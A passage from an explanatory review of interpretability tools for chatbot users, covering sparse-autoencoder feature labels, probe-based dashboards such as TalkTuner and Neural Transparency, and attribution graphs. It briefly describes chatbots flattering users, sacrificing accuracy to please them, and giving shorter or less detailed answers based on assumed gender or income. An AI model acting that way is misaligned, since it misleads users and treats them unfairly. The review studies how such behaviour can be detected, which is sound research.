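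A broad feature in a small dictionary can also split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, so whether the user sees "praise" or "encouraging a new venture" may depend on the dictionary's size. Either label could be fine, but a user who compares two displays of the same reply might think the displays conflict.

### Labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high label score shows that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on the open language models Pythia and on copies with random weights, which can't write a sentence. In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from the random copies got label scores close to those of features from the trained models.

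A random network still produces different numbers for different words, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "café" and a language model can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues replaced every token's starting numbers with fresh noise, which destroyed that information, scores fell to near chance. They also found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features of the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. The scores did not measure this difference. A well-tested label for something abstract, like praise, is therefore better evidence of learning than a label for a particular word.

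Korznikov and colleagues instead used real activations and made the autoencoder partly random. One version fixed the feature directions at random, another fixed the encoder, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. The partly random versions came close to fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), on how well single features detected known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The third version was less restrictive than it may seem, since its directions could still turn by about 37 degrees. Even so, a label score of 0.90 doesn't prove that a provider's dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

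### Do features change what the model does?

Guo and colleagues also measured how well different methods predict the effect of deleting a feature, across four pairs of models and autoencoders. Estimates based on how activations and outputs vary together got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of the cases where deletion had an effect. This is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the probe used only the final token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere. Estimates based on gradients were right in 91–97% of cases. Gradients need one extra backward pass through the model per prompt, so it would be practical for a display to rank features by their estimated effect on the reply.

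*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raising feature activations could help a model detect medical hazards it had missed. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, reviewed 400 patient cases and missed 79 of the 144 real hazards, although a probe on its activations could distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the top 20 to the levels seen in correctly detected cases, but this corrected none of the misses. Their autoencoder was weak, though. It was trained on about 63,000 token activations, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens, and its activations were far from sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active on each token.

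Other interventions have worked. The most famous is Golden Gate Claude, which the podcast The Cognitive Revolution uses to introduce the idea. Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level in a version of Claude, and the model brought the bridge into its replies. This is strong evidence that the feature can produce what its label describes, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes to a reply at its normal level, which is what the café user wants to know.

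*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) gives better evidence about normal levels. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 strongest features and deleted different combinations of them. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct. Adding up the effects of single features ranked new combinations almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.98 over 18 combinations of model and task. The effects of arbitrary directions covering the same part of the activation did not add up as well. On subject–verb agreement in one model, the sums left about 2% of the variation unexplained for learned features and 12% for arbitrary directions.

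The features seem to divide the activation in a way that suits the model's later computation, even if their labels are doubtful. Adding up the features' separate effects predicts their combined effect less well when people push features beyond their normal levels. When Ma and colleagues steered a model with several features at once on a hard knowledge test, predictions based on single-feature effects gave a rank correlation of 0.59, which rose to 0.78 when they also accounted for pairs of features.

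### The case for reading neurons after all

All of this assumes that neurons are too muddled to label, which some researchers now doubt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a behaviour through a model's MLP neurons gives as sparse a description as tracing it through autoencoder features. This shows that a few neurons can be enough to describe a behaviour, but not that a person could say what each one does.

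In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that people can often interpret individual neurons. Cammarata helped develop the superposition account but now thinks it came from primitive tools, poorly trained models and a wrong idea of what a neuron's job should look like. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, one of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image model, known since 2017, that responds to both cats and cars. It had become a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things, but Cammarata looked at it again and concluded that it detects V-shaped things.

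Cammarata thinks a finished neuron can seem to respond to unrelated things because neurons generalise step by step during training. One might begin by responding to the letter sequence "iy", as in "diy", and later respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Following the neuron's history shows how the things it responds to are connected. Cammarata also prefers to describe a neuron by what it lets through to other parts of the network, and thinks AI agents could do this kind of analysis at scale.

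If this holds up, it would help displays considerably. A neuron's value is part of the model itself, so there would be no separate dictionary and no reconstruction error. But people easily find a common thread in a list after seeing it, so the label "V-shaped things" should have to predict the neuron's response to new images, just as an autoencoder label should have to predict responses to new text. A researcher may also fully understand a neuron that acts as a gate, yet have no label for it that would mean anything to the person with the savings.

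### A detector that lists its evidence

Dugan and colleagues wrote their labels for a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Schools and journals use such detectors, and people accused of using AI usually can't see why a detector flagged their text.

The system runs a document through a version of Gemma 2 2B, computes features at four layers and records each feature's highest activation anywhere in the document. This discards where the feature fired and how often. It then drops every feature whose label scores below 0.7 and computes

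$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \beta_j h_j\Big)$$

where $h_j$ is a feature's highest activation, $\beta_j$ is its learned weight, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. An auditor can see the labels of the features with the largest products $\beta_j h_j$. Because the decision is just this sum, the list gives the real contributions to it.

Dugan and colleagues compared several detectors by F1 score, which is out of 100 here and falls when a detector misses AI text or wrongly flags human text.

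| Detector | Texts like its training data | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Labelled features of that detector | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Labelled features of the original Gemma model | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Grammar and punctuation features | 77.9 | 72.0 |

Surprisingly, labelled features from a model never trained to detect AI text generalised far better than the neural detector (third row). Requiring readable evidence did not reduce accuracy on the new texts.

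The labels are the weak point. Even with a rank correlation of 0.7, a feature may respond to something narrower or odder than its label, and a student would have to defend themselves against the label. The approach also works because people can replace the original detector with a simple sum. They can't do the same for a chatbot without changing it, because its reply comes from many layers of computation after the features.

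### Concepts built in during training

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a finished model, whereas the AI company Guide Labs released a model in February 2026 whose concepts were named from the start. According to the announcement, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), the model can trace any token it generates to its input, to understandable concepts and to its training data. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, June 2026) presents an interface that shows users these concepts. The interface runs on a version of the model tuned to follow instructions and is open by invitation.

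The company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), gives the details. Guide Labs used language models to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into a library of 33,732 concepts, mostly topics, with about 80 tones. A smaller model then tagged some 11 billion passages of training text with them. During training, a concept layer after the last transformer layer learned to predict these tags. It rewrites the final activation as $\hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$, so the score of each possible next token $y$ splits into three parts:

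$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

$W_y$ is the fixed list of numbers the model uses to score token $y$. The first part is a sum over named concepts. The second is a sum over concepts that the model learned on its own, which have no names in the library and are three times as numerous. The third is the remainder. Clarity's model could therefore calculate exactly how much a named concept added to the score of "wonderful", without an experiment.

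Guide Labs reports that 88% of the score, by size, passes through concepts, but this includes unnamed concepts, so the share a user could read is smaller. The split also covers only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers still determine how active each concept is, and the company does not claim that people can understand those layers. It also warns of concept leakage, where a concept labelled "sports", for example, might carry information about gender. The figure for "sports" would still be correct, but the label would describe only part of what was measured.

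Guide Labs had people check the labels against the tagged text, but not directly against the model. Nine annotators saw words typical of the passages tagged with each of 100 concepts, without the label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names out of 5 without knowing where the names came from. The library's labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The labels thus describe the tagged text well. To check the labels against the model, Guide Labs had a language model judge whether the words each concept promotes match its label, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

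The system uses a second model's representations to find training passages that resemble the output. According to the technical paper, this doesn't show whether those passages influenced the output, but a user who sees a source beside a sentence could easily assume that they did.

An outside test of steering went badly. In early 2026, before Clarity's launch, Basu and colleagues gave the model the same 400 patient cases and set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen levels. Oddly, switching those concepts off worked best. On the cases written by physicians, this corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, a statistically indistinguishable result. Guide Labs reports that a late version from the first stage of training did not steer reliably either, and blames the lack of steering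 during training. The company's own method adds a concept's direction at many layers, which differs from Basu and colleagues' intervention and is probably stronger. Even so, if "hazard" concepts affect a medical answer no more than random ones, a display that names them does not explain the answer.

### A "praise" feature in the café reply

Suppose the provider highlights "wonderful" and shows the label "praise". If the label has passed tests on new text, the user learns that the model's activation at that token contained a direction that usually accompanies praise. They could have learned nearly as much by reading the word itself. They would learn more if the same feature were already active at the end of their own message, because that would suggest that the model was already likely to write praise before it began its response.

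The label doesn't establish that the feature affected the reply. To test that, the provider would have to delete the feature and compare the result with deleting a random one. The café user would then know that the praise feature mattered, but not whether the business details, their excitement or a general habit activated it. Finding out requires either links between features, which circuit graphs try to supply, or a second message without the excitement to see whether the feature still activates.

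The user could infer even less from a missing label. If the list had no feature called "flattery", the user could not tell whether the compliment was honest or whether the dictionary had never learned a flattery feature, a narrower feature had absorbed it, or flattery lay in the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

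## Dashboards that read traits and beliefs about the user

Designers can choose which properties a dashboard shows, such as flattery or the user's age, and search the model's activations for a direction that correlates with each one. The dashboard is then a short, fixed set of gauges, which includes flattery if the designers choose it. A sparse autoencoder may never learn a feature for flattery, because nobody chooses its concepts in advance. The risk of choosing them is that the flattery gauge always gives a reading, even if it doesn't measure flattery.

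In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg envisioned this kind of dashboard, with gauges for the chatbot's model of the user, such as the age and gender it assumes, and for its model of itself, such as whether it is producing fact or fiction. The idea grew out of a conversation in Portuguese, a language that usually requires speakers to pick a gender for the person they address. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. In English, the same assumption could affect the advice without showing up in the grammar.

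Viégas and Wattenberg expected the readings to be unreliable and thought this was a reason to show them. On a Tesla's screen, for example, surrounding cars sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the car's picture of the road is imperfect. They also preferred plain gauges to cartoon faces, because a face implies far more than a reading can support.

Few people have built such dashboards. The three interfaces for lay users in the survey by Huang and colleagues are TalkTuner, which shows what the chatbot assumes about the user, and two versions of Neural Transparency, which show the chatbot's own traits. Most of the other interfaces it covers are for auditors and researchers. The survey shares authors with all three projects, and the same three people ran both Neural Transparency trials. Viégas and Wattenberg supervised TalkTuner. Altogether, 345 people took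 part in the trials, which used open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

### From a concept to a number

To build a linear probe, researchers collect conversations for which they already know the answer, such as whether the user is an older adult. They record the activation $x$ at one layer and token of each conversation, then fit a list of weights $\theta$ so that

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

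comes out near 1 for older adults and near 0 for everyone else. The product $\theta \cdot x$ multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, as in the detector of AI text. For a new conversation, the dashboard computes the same sum and shows $p$ as a percentage. This is the probe's confidence, though a user could easily take it for the chatbot's.

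A trait vector is simpler because it needs no fitting. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had Claude write five pairs of system prompts for each trait. (A system prompt is the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before a conversation.) For empathy, one prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. The chatbot answered 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, and another model filtered out responses that didn't fit their prompt. The trait vector is the difference between two averages:

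$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{compassionate}} - \bar{x}_{\text{detached}}$$

To score a new activation $a$, software projects it onto $v$, which measures how far $a$ extends in the direction of $v$. Take $a = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. Then $a \cdot v = 3 \times 0 + 4 \times 2 = 8$, and the length of $v$, written $\lVert v \rVert$, is 2. There are two ways to turn this into a score:

$$\frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{8}{2} = 4 \qquad\qquad \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2} = \frac{8}{4} = 2$$

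Dividing the dot product of $a$ and $v$ by $v$'s length gives the distance that $a$ reaches in $v$'s direction, which is 4. Dividing by the square of the length instead gives that distance as a multiple of $v$'s length, which is 2, or twice the gap between the average compassionate response and the average detached one. The 2025 trial gives the first formula, and *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses the second.

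Neither score can be shown on a gauge without rescaling, because traits have different ranges. Suppose the most empathetic behaviour the researchers can elicit scores 4 and the most toxic scores 2.5. A raw score of 2 is then half the maximum for empathy but 80% of the maximum for toxicity, so two bars of equal length would mislead the user. In both trials, the researchers therefore used system prompts to push each trait as far as possible in either direction. They divided positive scores by the highest score they found and negative scores by the size of the lowest, which puts every trait on a scale from −1 to 1. A full empathy bar means "as empathetic as our most extreme prompts made the model", so the length of any bar depends on how extreme those prompts were.

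Rescaling doesn't determine where zero should be. Both formulas place it at the origin, where every number in the activation is zero, but *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that activations are typically offset from the origin in a consistent direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises the assumption that the origin marks the absence of a behaviour, and measures from a chosen reference activation instead. In the example above, suppose a neutral conversation typically produces the activation (3, 5). Measured from there, $a$ is (0, −1) and its score is −0.5 instead of 2, so a dashboard that measures from the neutral activation would show "unempathetic" where one that measures from the origin would show "empathetic".

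The gauges also aren't independent. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.635 between the vectors for "outgoing" and "careless", on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. It attributes such overlaps to stereotypes in the training text. If a chatbot became more outgoing, its "careless" gauge would also rise, even if it made no more mistakes.

### What the chatbot assumes about the user

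*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial of the 2023 proposal. The system, TalkTuner, runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta. A panel beside the chat shows what the chatbot seems to assume about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updates as the conversation goes on.

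The researchers couldn't find suitable chats with labelled users, so they had language models role-play users with set attributes and trained the probes on the resulting 13,900 conversations. The software reads an attribute by appending an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applying the probe to its last token. On held-out role-played conversations, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time. Asking the chatbot directly worked much worse, and it declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations.

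High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that a chatbot has a model of the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score a predictor can reach from simple inputs without the model's activations. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some of their claims held up, while the text largely explained others. TalkTuner's probes are open to the same doubt because Chen and colleagues told the language models generating the conversations to make each user's attributes show. GPT-4, reading these conversations, agreed with the assigned age, gender and socioeconomic status 88–95% of the time. The probes may be recovering only what anyone could have read in the messages, so their accuracy can't establish whether the chatbot has a model of the user.

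Interventions provide better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message and added their weights to the activations while the chatbot wrote its answer. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and generated answers for two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, where guessing would get about half right. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer said there were no direct flights. The directions can clearly change answers, though the experiment doesn't show how much they matter at their normal strength.

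Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. All had at least a college degree, and 16 were students or researchers. After six turns, the panel matched what they had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. This gap may not hold in a larger sample, since only six women had chats of more than four turns. After one woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, the panel classified her as a man with some schooling.

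These figures measure how accurately the panel described the user, but to explain a reply, the panel has to show what the model assumed about the user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the panel showed him as female. The reading was wrong about him but apparently matched the chatbot's assumption, so it explained the suggestions well. Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times. When the panel showed a man after the remark about dresses, the chatbot may have assumed the user was a man, or the probe may have produced that reading without the chatbot assuming it. The panel looks the same in both cases. Participants in a Harvard workshop that Weaver describes similarly worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight.

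*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how well probes predict the model's belief about a user, whether or not that belief is true. The researchers give the model a conversation and then a multiple-choice question about the user, and treat the probabilities of its answers as its belief. They trained probes on artificial prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. On Llama 3.1, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. Accuracy on made-up users is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on real ones, though TalkTuner's accuracy probably wouldn't fall as far, because its role-played chats are more varied than those artificial prompts and its gender probe reached 0.85 on real Reddit comments.

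TalkTuner's controls may be its most useful part. They let users change the model's internal values without technical skill, for example by setting their gender to male and regenerating the answer. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses this way. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot planned only eight days after he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

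These discoveries call for caution because chatbots often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single regenerated answer can be shorter by chance. Moving the slider for one attribute, such as socioeconomic status, might also change what the model assumes about another, such as education. When Holmov and colleagues pushed Llama's belief about one attribute towards another value, its answers about that attribute changed in 78% of tests, and its answers about other attributes changed in 37%.

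The participants mostly liked the panel, and 11 wanted to use it again. Seven worried about privacy, and five felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately the panel described them. That is understandable but risky, because a chatbot can infer someone's age correctly and still give them bad advice.

### Gauges for the chatbot's own traits

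The café user would learn more from a gauge for flattery than from one for their own age, and Neural Transparency includes a flattery gauge. In its 2025 trial, 80 people each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. The software scored each prompt on eight traits by projecting the activation at the prompt's final token onto a vector for each trait. Before chatting, 42 participants saw the scores as a sunburst, a ring of wedges in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait. The other 38 saw only a list of the traits and their definitions.

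To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write prompts asking for each trait at five levels, then measured how much of the variation in scores the levels explained. This share was 73% to 90% for the best-measured traits, such as empathy and formality, about 56% for sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. All eight traits appeared in the same sunburst, with no warning to users that some scores were much less reliable than others.

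After ten minutes with their chatbots, people who had seen the display rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who had not. This difference of 0.46 standard deviations was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$). The change in trust during the chat did not differ significantly between the groups ($p = 0.437$), and the display group had been slightly, though not significantly, more trusting beforehand. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display increased trust. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, given the result for the change and the fact that this was the only one of their ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance.

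Nothing else differed much. Participants with the display wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, against 1.58 without it. Their final chatbots had similar trait scores, and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the display 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy or the session too short for the display to change what people did.

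Participants had also guessed the traits in advance, and their guesses differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 trait labels. They overestimated honesty and empathy, and underestimated sycophancy. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that users can't anticipate how a chatbot will behave. However, the guesses correlated with the scores for every trait (0.68 for empathy). People apparently had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, but they couldn't have known the scale, because its end points came from prompts they never saw.

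### The yardstick in the largest trial

The 2026 trial had 246 participants and used a display that changed during the conversation. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the display covered six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, roboticness and sophistication. After each user message, the software projected the activation at the message's final token onto each trait vector, so the scores were ready before the reply began.

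Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a display. In a second session, 81 people again had none, 85 saw a sunburst that the software computed once from the system prompt, and 80 saw a sunburst that updated at every turn, with a chart of past scores and alerts for large swings. The chatbot was a helpful assistant in one session and a bold role-playing character in the other. Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat. Their error was

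$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the participant's rating of trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the model's score, both from −1 to 1. The main analysis compared the ratings after the chat with the model's average scores over the whole conversation.

People with either display had lower errors than people without one ($d = -0.36$), and people with the updating display had lower errors than people with the static one ($d = -0.32$). Here $d$ is the difference between group averages in standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, −0.36 means that about 64% of people with a display did better than the average person without one. The benefit was mostly in chats with the role-playing character.

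Karny and colleagues infer that the displays helped people understand the model's behaviour. But $s_t$ is the same score that the updating display shows, so a lower error shows that people read and remembered the display, which could still be wrong about the model. If the "empathy" gauge actually showed the length of the user's last message, people who watched it would still end up closer to its average reading than people who had never seen it.

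Karny and colleagues reply that participants weren't just "seeing the answer", because they had to judge the whole conversation and not one turn. Forming an impression of six changing readings over ten minutes does take more effort than copying down a number. But an average of those readings is still information about the display. The largest effect ($d = -0.49$) also came from the ratings before the chat, when the sunburst was right beside the rating form. Karny and colleagues describe that task mainly as a comprehension check.

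In the first session, without a display, people's errors rose after they had talked to the chatbot for ten minutes, from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a chatbot's outputs isn't enough to understand it. But the errors measure how far people's descriptions are from the scores, so the rise could also mean that the scores don't describe what the chatbot does.

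Their validation only partly addresses this. Claude wrote 100 system prompts for each of the six traits, specifying the trait at ten levels, and these levels explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for every trait. Three people, one of them an author, rated a sample of the prompts and were off by about one level on average. This is much better than in the 2025 trial, and it shows that the score rises with the trait level specified in the system prompt. However, the raters judged the prompts, not the chatbot's replies, and most conversations don't specify a trait level. The test also can't detect a misplaced zero, because adding 0.4 to every score would leave the explained variation unchanged but turn many "unempathetic" readings into "empathetic" ones.

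An independent measure would settle much of this. People who had never seen the scores could rate the transcripts, or participants could predict how the chatbot would answer a new message. The trial does show that ordinary people can follow a changing display while they chat. Only participants without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, so the display may also have kept the others modest about theirs.

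### Kind words and a negative empathy score

One participant, P224, disagreed with the display. After asking the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and breaking into audiobook narration, P224 described it as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. The display's empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38 with a low of −0.64. P224 had looked at the display but decided to judge from the text.

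Karny and colleagues treat this as a user's error. They agree that the replies seemed supportive, but they look to the activations because the text may not show what produced it. A model might sacrifice accuracy to please the user without any sign of this in its answer. This is a good argument for an honesty gauge, since a reader often can't tell whether a claim is true. The argument is weaker for an empathy gauge, because a person looking for advice on making friends mostly wants a considerate reply and can judge that by reading it.

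The way the researchers built the empathy vector suggests another explanation. In their example prompt for the negative end, they ask the chatbot to be detached, focus only on facts and dismiss the user's feelings. A good answer about audiobook work would also focus on facts, which could lower the score even if the answer wasn't cold towards the user. The other cases fit this pattern. P229's nine questions ranged from national politics to retirement savings, and the empathy score averaged −0.46. For P146, it fell to −0.65 after a question about a retirement account. Projections onto other directions also vary with the type of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely a model's activations matched its usual assistant character. The activations drifted away from that character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but hardly at all in coding.

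P146 also provides the best evidence for the display. This participant saw only the static sunburst, which showed the chatbot as slightly empathetic (+0.08), but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live scores, which P146 couldn't see, had averaged −0.51 over the last nine turns, so they do sometimes match what people notice in the text.

P224 was probably right about the replies, though perhaps too generous in giving a perfect rating. The display may have correctly measured something else, such as the chatbot preparing to give practical information. The researchers could have tested this by pushing the activation towards the compassionate end and checking whether the replies became kinder. Neither Neural Transparency trial reports changing activations along its own trait vectors, so neither shows that the quantities on the gauges affect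 what the chatbot writes.

### The sycophancy gauge

Before the 2026 trial, Karny and colleagues simulated conversations that included messages designed to elicit each trait. With the assistant prompt, the empathy messages raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while the sycophancy messages raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. In the role-playing setting, the sycophancy score rose by 0.14.

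A change of 0.06 is just 3% of a scale that runs from −1 to 1, and few users would notice it. Karny and colleagues still count the result as a success because every score moved in the intended direction. Llama may have stayed honest when baited, or it may have flattered the user without the gauge detecting it. The score changes don't show which happened, but anyone could have checked by reading the simulated replies.

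The gauge also treats honesty as the opposite of sycophancy, so a reply can't score high on both. But praise for a café can be both flattering and true if the business plan is good. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that going along with a user and agreeing on the facts occupy separate regions of the activations, which is another reason to doubt that one line can represent both.

If the café user sees a long green wedge for "honest" beside the praise, they might conclude that the chatbot sincerely thinks their plan is good, and invest the savings. But the software computed that wedge before the chatbot wrote anything about the café. The wedge may mean only that the activation at the end of the user's message didn't resemble those from the sycophantic answers the researchers used to build the vector.

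## Circuit graphs

Feature labels and trait gauges show only what a model represents at some point in a conversation. Circuit graphs try to show what led to that representation and what it went on to affect. A circuit is the part of a model's computation responsible for a particular behaviour, such as naming a state's capital. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the best-known way of drawing one, the attribution graph. Each graph covers a single token of the response to a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its arrows show how strongly one feature influenced another. Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin and the planned rhyme "rabbit".

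### Building a readable substitute

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, so it can't show how the model got from one activation to the next. A transcoder can do this for the MLPs. It takes the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues trained a version whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

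$$z_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the prediction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

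Once features replace all the MLPs, the substitute can run on its own, and researchers can check whether its output matches the original's. For a small 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But a substitute that picks a different token half the time on these harder cases is a poor guide to the original.

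The researchers therefore correct the substitute model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the features' errors at every layer and token, and add those errors back in as error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights and each layer's rescaling factors at the values the original computed. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match isn't evidence that the features are good, because worse features would get larger corrections.

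The corrections are substantial. The reconstruction error was about 22% for Haiku and 12% for the small model. In one example graph, features accounted for 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output. An error node has no label and no incoming arrows, so influence cannot be traced back past it. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

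### Computing the arrows

Once attention is frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target $t$ on this prompt. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to the total that determines whether it activates. For example, a "say Austin" feature might receive 4 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", −1 from a feature for other Southern cities and 2 from an error node, for a total of 8.

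A feature can also act through other features. To measure this, the researchers ignore the minus signs and turn each target's incoming arrows into shares. "Texas" then supplies 4 of 10, or 0.4, of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the word "Austin", the path through it is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a direct arrow from "Texas" to the word is worth another 0.1, the total influence of "Texas" is 0.3. With all the shares in a grid $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

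$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

These totals rank the nodes by importance but don't show whether each node's influence was positive or negative. A feature that strongly suppressed "Austin" therefore ranks as high as one that promoted it equally strongly.

### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then drop the weakest arrows between them. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the arrows. They compared several cut-offs on one prompt, in which the small model completed an acronym. Completeness here is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from other nodes still in the graph, with important nodes weighted more heavily.

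| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher then reads examples of text that activate each feature, labels the features, and merges those that play the same role into a supernode, shown as a single box. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered in that prompt.

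The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress a box in the original model, usually by setting its features to the negative of their normal values, and check whether later boxes and the output change as the arrows predict. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it points to directly, because the arrows come from the same arithmetic. The informative results are therefore the effects further along and on the output.

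Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. That is fairly good, but accuracy falls as effects pass through more layers. When the researchers changed a value in both the corrected substitute and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over subsequent layers. The researchers also often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change the output, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

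Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours per graph and one graph per token, a 200-token reply would take 400 hours to analyse in full.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

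Addition allows an unusually strict check on the labels. Researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid.

For 36 + 59, the graph had three main paths:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 fed a feature for adding two such numbers, which fed a feature for "the sum is near 92".
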